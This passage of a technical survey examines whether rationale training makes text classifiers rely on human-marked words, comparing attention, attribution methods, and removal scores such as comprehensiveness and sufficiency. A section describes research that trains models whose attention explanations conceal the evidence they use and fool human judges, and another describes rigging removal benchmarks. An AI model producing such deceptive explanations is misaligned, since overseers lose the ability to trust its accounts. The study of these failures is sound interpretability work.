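In both reviews, removing the marked words brings the total below 0.5 and changes the prediction, so the classifier depends on those words. Yet agreement is higher for the long review by ROC AUC and for the short one by average precision and cosine similarity.

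As in the soup review, a classifier that relied only on "waiter" could have the same scores, and so the same disagreement. The disagreement therefore isn't evidence for or against a classifier's use of its rationale.

Pieke's finding that rationale training increased agreement with people holds on every measure, at least relative to plain BERT. The broader claim that the rationale-trained model agrees best with people does not hold on every measure, because the marked-words-only model comes first by cosine similarity on all three datasets and by every measure on beer reviews. For restaurant reviews, ROC AUC and precision-recall area also give nearly unrelated rankings of the reviews on which the model agrees most with people.

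Consistent results across the measures can still hide a difference in how two models reach their predictions. Pieke shows a negative beer review on which the rationale-trained model and plain BERT had almost the same agreement with the annotator. Their ROC AUCs were 0.493 and 0.492, their precision-recall areas 0.219 and 0.224, and their cosine similarities 0.297 and 0.278. Yet plain BERT correctly classified the review as negative with a confidence of 0.82, while the rationale-trained model classified it as positive with a confidence of 0.91.

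## When the model was trained to agree

Pieke's rationale-trained model agreed with people more than plain BERT did. But Pieke measured agreement using attention weights, and a training penalty had pushed those weights towards the words people marked. The higher score therefore shows that the penalty worked. It is only weak evidence that the model uses the marked words, because a model can satisfy the penalty in its attention weights and compute its answer in other parts of the network.

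An attribution method is guided if the penalty covers it, and any other method applied to the same model is unguided. Researchers still rely on guided scores. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a penalty that pulls attention towards human annotations, and calls the resulting explanations both plausible and faithful. Muscato and colleagues reimplemented this method and also took the model's rationale from the attention trained with the penalty.

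The penalty can fail to change the answer. Suppose, for example, that a model has one attention head and predicts "negative" for the soup review only because of "waiter". The head multiplies each word's attention weight by the word's value, which is a single number here but a vector in real models, and adds up the products. If the total is above 0.5, the model predicts "negative".

| | "cold" | "rude" | "waiter" | Each of the other six words |
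|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention before rationale training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Value before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention after rationale training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Value after | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The total is 0.60 both times, and all of it comes from "waiter", but the ROC AUC of the attention weights rises from 0.43 to 1.00.

A model with several layers has other ways to use "waiter" without attending to it directly in the final layer. An early layer can copy information about "waiter" into the representation of "rude", so that final-layer attention to "rude" also draws on "waiter". The classification token can also collect this information in an early layer and keep it through the residual connection, which bypasses the final layer's attention.

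### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about what attention weights explain long before they tested rationale training this way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text word by word and passes information along. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with how much the output changed when they removed the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with removal. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they used a network that processes each word separately, so the weaker correlation in recurrent networks is probably due partly to the mixing of information between words.

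Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the model. In one negative film review, the original weight on "waste" was high, but very different weights, with the emphasis on "was", gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are probably enough to identify the diagnosis. They suggested tying attention weights to human rationales as one possible remedy.

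Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would compute those weights. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many sets of 179 weights lead to the same yes-or-no prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if another exists.

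To test the claim more fairly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. This worked. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But its attention was quite far from the original's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

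Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word in isolation. With the original model's weights, it had an F1 score of 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 for uniform weights and 0.700 for weights from a model trained to produce different ones. They concluded that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the test measures whether the highly weighted words are useful to a second classifier. Human annotations would presumably do well on it too, so a high score doesn't show that the original model used those words.

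### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide words that they needed. Their penalty was

−λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total attention on the forbidden words. In one task, they joined each film-review sentence to a random sentence from Wikipedia and forbade attention to the review. BERT's average attention on the review fell from 59% to less than 0.01%, while its accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.9%. Without the review sentence, BERT was right only 50.4% of the time, so the model with almost no attention on the review must still have been using it.

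Manipulated attention also fooled people. Pruthi and colleagues built models that predicted from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, using data in which gender was a strong clue. Three graduate students saw 50 predictions with each kind of attention highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw manipulated attention, although both kinds of model relied on gender and were about equally accurate.

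The researchers also examined how the models got around the penalty. In a task where pronouns determined the label, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. A recurrent network still got more than 99% of the labels right, because the neighbouring words' representations already contained the information from the pronouns. A model that didn't mix information between words fell to about 50%. Training had made that model's pronoun vectors much longer, which offset their low attention weights, as in the soup example.

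On the film-review task, however, the two simpler kinds of model lost accuracy as their attention on the review fell, perhaps because they had too little capacity to meet both demands. BERT, the largest model tested, did not lose accuracy.

### Scores that the penalty did not cover

Rationale training is meant to draw a model's attention towards words that people chose, not to deceive. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether it still leaves the model's use of evidence unchanged. They trained BigBird, a transformer built for long texts, on 6,920 film-review sentences, with 15 random seeds for each kind of training. The ordinary version added a weighted penalty to the label loss, as in Pieke's experiment, while a stricter version put a hard limit on the penalty. They applied six attribution methods to the models and compared the scores with human annotations on 872 other sentences from the same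 source.

The table gives the average ROC AUCs, with the guided method in bold.

| Method | No rationales | Attention guided, ordinary penalty | Rollout guided, ordinary penalty | Attention guided, hard limit | Rollout guided, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer attention | 0.356 | **0.786** | 0.370 | **0.876** | 0.632 |
| Attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.279 | **0.287** | 0.282 | **0.891** |
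| Input-times-gradient | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.676 |
| ALTI | 0.590 | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.683 | 0.879 |
| DecompX | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.813 |
| DecompX with classifier | 0.585 | 0.584 | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.769 |

With the ordinary penalty on attention, attention's ROC AUC more than doubled, from 0.356 to 0.786, while the ROC AUC for DecompX with the classifier barely changed, from 0.585 to 0.584. Average precision followed the same pattern, rising from 0.398 to 0.767 for attention and slipping from 0.598 to 0.595 for DecompX with the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the penalty mostly made attention a less faithful account of the model and did little to make the model rely on the marked words.

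The unguided methods are sensitive enough to detect a change, since all of their scores rose substantially when training altered the whole network (last column).

The rise in ALTI from 0.590 to 0.645 when attention was the guided method is harder to explain. The gain is almost six times its standard error, estimated from the spread between seeds. Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on the attention penalty alone, without any sentiment labels, and these scored 0.782 with ALTI but only 0.530 with DecompX. ALTI scores therefore seem to respond to changes in final-layer attention that barely affect DecompX. This may also explain the smaller rise in the ordinary models, although those models may have come to rely slightly more on the marked words.

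The change also seems to have stayed near the top of the network. The ROC AUC of rollout, which covers all layers, remained at 0.279, while that of final-layer attention rose by 0.43. If attention in the lower layers had moved towards the marks, rollout's score should have risen too. Further evidence supports this. Ferreira and colleagues compared each attribution method's word rankings in models trained with and without rationales. Guiding attention changed the attention rankings but left the other methods' rankings largely unchanged.

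Guiding rollout with the ordinary penalty had almost no effect on any method, including rollout itself. The average penalty ended at 0.064, although models trained on the penalty alone reached 0.032. It was evidently easier for the model to learn the labels and ignore the marks.

### Forcing the whole model to comply

For the stricter version, Ferreira and colleagues first trained models on the penalty alone to find out how low it could go. They then minimised the label loss on the condition that the penalty stay close to that minimum. In symbols, training looks for the lowest label loss subject to

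attention penalty ≤ b,

where b is the limit. The weight on the penalty adjusts during training to enforce it.

Even a hard limit on final-layer attention left the gradient and DecompX scores about the same. A limit on rollout was harder to meet without changing those scores, since rollout depends on the attention in every layer. With this limit, DecompX rose from 0.575 to 0.813 and input-times-gradient from 0.507 to 0.676. These models probably did depend more on the marked words, but they were also worse classifiers. The table shows F1 scores on three kinds of unfamiliar reviews.

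| | Yelp | IMDb (films) | Amazon (films and TV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 0.944 | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Attention guided, ordinary penalty | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.841 |
| Attention guided, hard limit | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.834 |
| Rollout guided, hard limit | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.814 |

The hard limit on rollout lowered F1 from 0.944 to 0.911 on test sentences from the same source as the training data. The models in the second row, which made small gains on unfamiliar reviews, had DecompX scores that did not change. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that rationale training improves the average partly by producing fewer runs that generalise badly.

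They offer two explanations for the drop in performance. Annotators may miss words that help a model, as Zaidan and colleagues' deletion experiment suggested. Or the penalty may force the network to combine its evidence awkwardly, for example by collecting it all in one layer.

This trade-off may be avoidable. With a hard limit on input-times-gradient, the unguided ALTI and DecompX scores rose to 0.748 and 0.648, and F1 on 50 Yelp reviews was 0.945, against 0.937 without rationales. This is weak evidence, because each review is 2% of the set and only about a third of the training runs met both objectives.

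High agreement from an unguided method is also limited evidence that a model has learned to judge sentiment. Models trained only on the rollout penalty, without sentiment labels, had a DecompX score of 0.833, higher than any model in the table. Their output may well depend on words like "dull" and "wonderful", but they couldn't have learned which one is praise.

### Agreement on unfamiliar reviews

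Ferreira and colleagues repeated the comparison on full-length film reviews and on the 50 Yelp reviews they had annotated. The full-length reviews are about films, like the training sentences, but they come from a different source and are far longer. They are too long for ALTI and DecompX. The guided method is again in bold.

| Reviews | Method | No rationales | Attention guided, ordinary penalty | Attention guided, hard limit | Rollout guided, hard limit |
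|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Final-layer attention | 0.700 | **0.746** | **0.688** | 0.711 |
| Film | Attention rollout | 0.496 | 0.491 | 0.481 | **0.628** |
| Film | Input-times-gradient | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.560 | 0.593 |
| Yelp | Final-layer attention | 0.519 | **0.697** | **0.760** | 0.672 |
| Yelp | Attention rollout | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.374 | **0.694** |
| Yelp | Input-times-gradient | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.588 |
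| Yelp | DecompX with classifier | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.655 |

With the ordinary penalty, guided attention's gain in agreement with the human annotations carried over to both kinds of review, though it was smaller than on the original sentences. On the Yelp reviews, agreement rose from 0.519 to 0.697. Input-times-gradient and DecompX, the two unguided methods that don't depend only on attention weights, show no such improvement, so checking only attention could mislead someone into concluding that the model had learned to look for the right evidence in a new domain.

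On film reviews, the hard limit on attention slightly lowered its ROC AUC, from 0.700 to 0.688, but raised its average precision from 0.277 to 0.317. More of the top-ranked words were ones annotators had marked, but other marked words must have moved down the ranking.

Agreement also did not predict which runs would do well on unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relationship across runs between agreement on the original sentences, measured with DecompX, and F1 on full-length film reviews. Agreement on the film and Yelp reviews, measured with input-times-gradient, was no better a predictor, and neither was F1 on the original sentences. This result is weaker than the comparison of attribution methods. Runs with the same kind of training differ little in agreement, so a modest relationship would be hard to detect, especially with only 50 Yelp reviews.

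The study uses one pretrained model and one task, and many of its marks don't come directly from annotators. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently because the problem lies in the training method, but that may be too confident. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tried rationale training with four models on six datasets and found that its benefits for classification in new domains varied with the task and the model. They measured classification performance rather than unguided agreement, but the variation is a reason to repeat Ferreira and colleagues' test before applying its result to another model.

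### The same problem with images

In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) altered the explanations of a network that detects lung conditions in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned one version so that its Grad-CAM maps fell inside the regions radiologists had marked, and another so that its maps fell outside them. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the hit rate (a measure like the Pointing Game) was 0.11 for the original network, 0.58 for the first fine-tuned version and 0.03 for the second. The ROC AUC of the diagnoses was nearly the same for all three, at 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83.

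Baniecki and colleagues argue that agreement with human masks therefore evaluates a model and an explanation method together, rather than the method alone. Their example is extreme. In further tests with 12 combinations of network and explanation method, the two versions differed by at most 0.17 in the share of the map's total score that lay inside the marked region. Each network came from a single random seed. The researchers also didn't alter the marked regions to see whether the diagnoses changed, so the fine-tuning may have changed what the networks used as well as what the maps showed.

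*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares guided and unguided methods more directly, on images with a misleading patch in one corner. After training with a penalty on explanations that highlighted the patch, the models generally recovered their accuracy on test images. The guided method no longer highlighted the corner, but some unguided methods still did. The recovered accuracy suggests that the models had largely stopped relying on the patch. If so, those unguided maps were wrong. Since unguided methods can also be wrong, relying on just one is risky.

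### A procedure for rationale-trained models

These results suggest the following checks before anyone treats agreement as evidence about a rationale-trained model.

1. Train comparison models on the same texts and labels without rationales, using several seeds for each kind of training. An ALTI score of 0.645 looks like mild success until you see that models trained without rationales score 0.590. Models trained on randomly placed marks are a useful further control.

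2. Use the guided score to check that the penalty took effect. If it barely rises, as with the ordinary penalty on rollout, the models haven't learned to agree, and the experiment can't show what agreement does.

3. Score all the models with at least two unguided methods that work in different ways, such as input-times-gradient and DecompX. Rollout is a poor choice if attention is the guided method, because both come from the same weights. Compare each gain over the models without rationales with the spread between seeds. For Ferreira and colleagues' models with the ordinary penalty on attention, the gain was 0.430 for attention, −0.001 for input-times-gradient and 0.003 for DecompX.

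4. Calculate agreement separately for each layer, as Ferreira and colleagues did with the methods that allow it. If the final layer matches the marks but the lower layers look like those of a model trained without rationales, the model may be gathering other evidence before it reaches the layer that the penalty covers.

5. Don't use the unguided scores to choose between models or penalty weights. A developer who tries 20 penalty weights and keeps the model with the best DecompX score has made DecompX a target as well, and needs another method, or an intervention on the words themselves, to check the result.

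## Removing or keeping the marked evidence

DeYoung and colleagues turned the test of removing words and running the model again into two scores that many later papers report. If p(x) is the model's probability for its original prediction on the full text x, and R is a rationale, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

Both scores measure the change in the probability of the originally predicted label, even if the model would label the altered text differently. High comprehensiveness means this probability drops sharply when the rationale is removed. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction. Either score is negative if the probability rises after the change.

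For example, suppose a classifier gives the soup review a 0.50 probability of being negative with no words as input. "Waiter" adds 0.30, "rude" adds 0.10 and "cold" adds 0.05, so the probability for the full review is 0.95. Without "cold" and "rude", the words people marked, it is 0.80. With only those two words, it is 0.65. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. The marked words affect the prediction, but "waiter" affects it more.

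### Which words to remove

The same calculation works for any set of words. Here it is for the words humans marked, the two words the classifier scored highest (assuming its attribution scores are faithful), and two random words (averaged over all pairs).

| Words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks: "cold", "rude" | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
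| Top-scored: "waiter", "rude" | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Random pair | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Comparing the human marks with random words tests whether the model relies on what people marked more than on arbitrary words. Here it does, but only slightly. Comparing the top-scored words with random words tests whether the attribution scores are faithful, regardless of what people marked. The gap between the top-scored words and the human marks indicates how much of the model's evidence the annotators left out. In this case, they left out "waiter". All three sets need the same number of words, because removing more words usually has a larger effect.

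In this classifier, each word makes a fixed contribution, so the two scores always add up to 0.45 and either can be calculated from the other. They carry different information when words interact. If either "cold" or "rude" is enough for a confident "negative", a rationale containing only "cold" has a comprehensiveness of 0, because "rude" is still in the text. Its sufficiency is also 0, because "cold" alone gives the same confidence as the full text. In "not good", by contrast, removing "not" changes the prediction, but "not" alone is weak evidence, so the rationale "not" does well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

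To test attribution scores, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep only the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. In their results, agreement and removal scores can diverge. LIME, one of the methods in the table, removes many random groups of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

| Dataset | Scores | Precision-recall area | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
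|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Medical trials | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Medical trials | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Medical trials | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

On film reviews, attention agrees with people better than LIME does, but removing LIME's top words has a larger effect. This may be partly because LIME ranks words by removing them, much as the test does. On the medical trials, attention agrees with people far better than chance, yet removing its top words has no more effect than removing random ones. The medical classifier may have made little use of the text, since its F1 score was only 0.429 and no method found words whose removal lowered its confidence by more than 0.046 on average.

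### Human rationales often do poorly

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both tests to the human rationales in six datasets. To calculate sufficiency, they counted negative drops in probability as zero and subtracted the drop from 1, so that higher is better. Their most accurate model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Removing the human rationales lowered its confidence by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers, so the same rationales can score lower with a more accurate model.

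Some of the low scores seem to come from evidence the annotators left unmarked. One text had to support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotators did not mark the album's title, and the sufficiency of their marks was 0.005. In an abusive comment with two insults, they marked only one, and comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult was enough for the model.

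In another example, the marks seem adequate and the model is at fault. The text described a man sitting on a couch, and the claim was that he was lying down. Sufficiency was 0.002, because the model had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. A low score on human marks can therefore mean that the marks are incomplete, that the model relies on other evidence, or that it can't interpret the marked words on their own.

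A high score can be misleading too. Annotators had nothing to mark in the comment "makes sense. have a good one", which contains no personal attack. This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it gets no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the model's output for an empty input. Leaving aside the limits that keep the scores between 0 and 1, their formulas amount to

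corrected comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without R)) / (p(x) − p(empty)),

corrected sufficiency = (p(R alone) − p(empty)) / (p(x) − p(empty)).

A higher score is now better for both. In the soup review, the human marks score 0.33 on each, the pair "waiter" and "rude" scores 0.89, and a random pair scores 0.22.

After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more sufficient than an empty text. The correction also removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims in FEVER, the claim-checking dataset, so that gap had come mostly from the model's bias towards one label. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained. The correction is least reliable when the model is almost as confident without any text as with it, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

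Carton and colleagues also dropped random parts of the human rationales to see how quickly the scores fell. For film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, which suggests that the marked words were largely redundant. For the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, where each answer depends on several sentences, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. They also found that both scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, so a small difference in scores between two models may depend on when training stopped.

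### The same tests on unfamiliar reviews

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras expected attribution scores to become less faithful on unfamiliar data. They trained a BERT model on each of six datasets: film-review sentences, full film reviews from IMDb, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each model on its own kind of review and on two others. Each time, they removed the highest-scoring tokens or kept only those, using the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They corrected the results for a blank input, as Carton and colleagues had done, and averaged them.

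They compared random scores with five attribution methods: attention weights; scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient; input-times-gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the text; and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input. The table shows four of these sets of scores for the model trained on Yelp. Higher is better for both measures.

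| Tested on | Measure | Random | Attention | Scaled attention | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Comprehensiveness | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Film sentences | Comprehensiveness | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Full film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Yelp | Sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Film sentences | Sufficiency | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
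| Full film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness rises from 0.16 on familiar reviews to 0.21 and 0.23 on unfamiliar ones, but random scores rise by the same amount. Its lead over them stays at 0.04, so the increase doesn't show that its explanations became more faithful. For sufficiency on film sentences, comparing with random scores reverses the conclusion, because scaled attention rises from 0.32 to 0.45 while its lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04.

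This also happens with models other than the Yelp one. F1 was lower on unfamiliar reviews in all 12 comparisons, but removing random words had a larger effect in ten of them. The paper doesn't establish why. Perhaps models are less certain about unfamiliar text, so any missing words affect them more.

Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats random scores there. Some methods fail this test. When the model trained on instrument reviews labelled grocery reviews, removing the words with the most attention gave a comprehensiveness of 0.22, less than the 0.27 for random words. But some of the increases on unfamiliar data are real. Scaled attention beat random scores on every dataset, and with the Yelp model its lead in comprehensiveness grew from 0.08 to 0.15 on full film reviews.

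The random baseline has to come from the same domain as the score. Comparing DeepLift's 0.23 on full film reviews with the random score of 0.12 on Yelp would make DeepLift's lead look almost three times as large as it is. Similarly, to test whether a film-review classifier uses the words people marked in restaurant reviews, a researcher should compare removing those words with removing the same number of random words from the same reviews.

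### The objection to deleting words

Deleting the marked words can leave broken text, such as "The soup was and the waiter was", which a classifier is unlikely to have seen in training. If its confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the broken text. A random baseline helps, since deleting random words also breaks the text, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because deleting "cold" and "rude" may leave a stranger text than deleting "the" and "and".

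One reply is to retrain the model after the removal. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain". It removes the top-ranked parts of every input, trains new models on the reduced data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new models were trained on incomplete inputs, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed. The researchers repeated the training five times for each setting because it is partly random.

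However, *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model used. Suppose a restaurant-review classifier relies entirely on "waiter". If that word is removed from the training reviews, a new classifier can learn from "cold" and "rude" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then indicate that "waiter" hardly matters, although the original classifier depended on it. For image explanations, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

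Retraining is still useful for evaluating the human marks themselves. Carton and colleagues compared an ordinary RoBERTa model with one trained only on the marked words, and tested both on marked words alone. The model trained on marked words was more accurate in four of the six datasets, with a large gain on e-SNLI. Human rationales therefore appear insufficient partly because the ordinary model is unfamiliar with such short inputs.

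Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained classifiers on only the words that each attribution method ranked highest. They expected methods with better removal scores to select better words for training, but only four of the 36 rank correlations were statistically significant. Each correlation covers just five methods, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. Even so, scores from the original model and results from retraining can't substitute for each other.

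Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state the objection differently. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words is clearly what lowered its confidence, because nothing else changed. But the model's response to a text with words removed may depend on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights, rather than on anything it learned from data. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. If a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol, every explanation depends on the model's output for that symbol, which never appeared in its sentiment training.

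Their solution is to train the model on incomplete texts from the start. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a researcher test individual predictions of the model that will be used.

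The extra training also changed the removal scores. The table gives comprehensiveness for LIME, converted to probabilities.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the basis of e-SNLI) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Comprehensiveness fell by more than a quarter on four of the five datasets. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can inflate the scores, since it is easier to find words whose removal sends an ordinary model's confidence towards 0. That is plausible, but the two columns of scores come from different models. Training on incomplete texts may also teach a model to rely on more words, so that removing a few lowers its confidence less.

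Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words when a model can't be retrained. Replacing the words with the mask symbol or blocking all attention to them worked best. Deleting the same words outright, or replacing their numerical representations with zeros, often reduced accuracy by several points more. Papers should therefore report which words they removed and how.

Unfamiliar inputs also let developers manipulate removal scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a step that detects whether the model has received a full or altered text and adjusts the output depending on which it is. On the medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2 out of 100. A high removal score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the marked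 text if the developer had a reason to optimise the score.

### When the tests rank explanations in opposite orders

The tests can disagree even without these problems. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the change in the model's output when someone alters the input. Their proof uses four alterations, each removing one feature, and infidelity is the average squared error of the four predictions.

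Their example has four features, which can be treated as the words of a short text. The model's output for the full text, converted to a probability, is 1.00. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth word lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. These drops don't predict the outputs for pairs of words. The first and second words alone give 0.05, the second and third 0.35, the third and fourth 0.30, and the first and fourth 0.25. The table compares three explanations, with the best result for each criterion in bold.

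| Scores for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | First and second | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | Second and third | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | Third and fourth | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single word, but its top two words are almost useless on their own. The third names two words, and removing both lowers the model's output to just 0.05. The disagreement comes entirely from how the words combine. The model isn't erratic, since adding a word never lowers its output.

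The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in real classifiers. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reversals are not measurement errors, so more precise measurement would not remove them. A list of words can mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that they are enough to produce it. Attribution scores can also be a forecast of what happens when each word changes. These are different claims, and calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which one is meant.

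They describe eight published criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They propose that anyone evaluating explanations state these choices and justify them by how the explanation will be used.

Their main case is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide among the factors the difference between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons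 names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender who uses the Shapley method has to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide what an applicant is told, when one purpose of the notice is to help people correct errors. They don't conclude that the method is wrong. They are more definite about the approved profile, which they think should be close to the approval threshold.

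This argument favours comprehensiveness as the test of whether a classifier uses the words people marked, because use means that the prediction depends on those words. Sufficiency is still needed because the model may be able to reach the same prediction from either the marked or the unmarked words. Removing the marked words then has no effect, and only a test that keeps them alone shows that the model can use them. Neither score shows which criterion is right about a given model, so some researchers test both on evidence whose role they already know.

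### A hate speech model with both kinds of score

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, by Brage Eilertsen and colleagues, reports agreement and removal scores side by side. The researchers trained BERT to classify English posts as normal, offensive or hateful, and applied their attention penalty to one attention head, using majority marks. The table compares this model with ordinary BERT and an earlier form of rationale training, using attention as the explanation for all three.

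| | F1 from intersection over union | Token F1 | Precision-recall area | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Earlier rationale training | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| New rationale training | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The first agreement score is about four times as high as for ordinary BERT, but comprehensiveness is 0.03 lower, a small difference given the standard deviation of 0.019 between training runs. Sufficiency improved, and the model was slightly more confident when given only the high-attention words than when given the full post. The new training therefore seems to have produced rationales that are enough for the prediction, without making the prediction depend more on them. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the model also uses the wider context.

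Even the gain in agreement is inconsistent, since the precision-recall area is lower than for ordinary BERT. The figures for the two comparison models come from earlier work, so differences in implementation may also affect the comparison. When Eilertsen and colleagues switched off their own penalty, the first agreement score fell from 0.130 to 0.019.

The contrast is sharper in Portuguese. LIME explanations of an ordinary Portuguese BERT model scored 0.586 for agreement and 0.909 for comprehensiveness. Attention in the rationale-trained version agreed better with people, at 0.716, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.454. Part of this gap probably comes from LIME's advantage in removal tests, and comprehensiveness varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 0.114). Still, choosing by agreement alone would favor the attention explanation, even though removing the words it marks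 affects its model about half as much.

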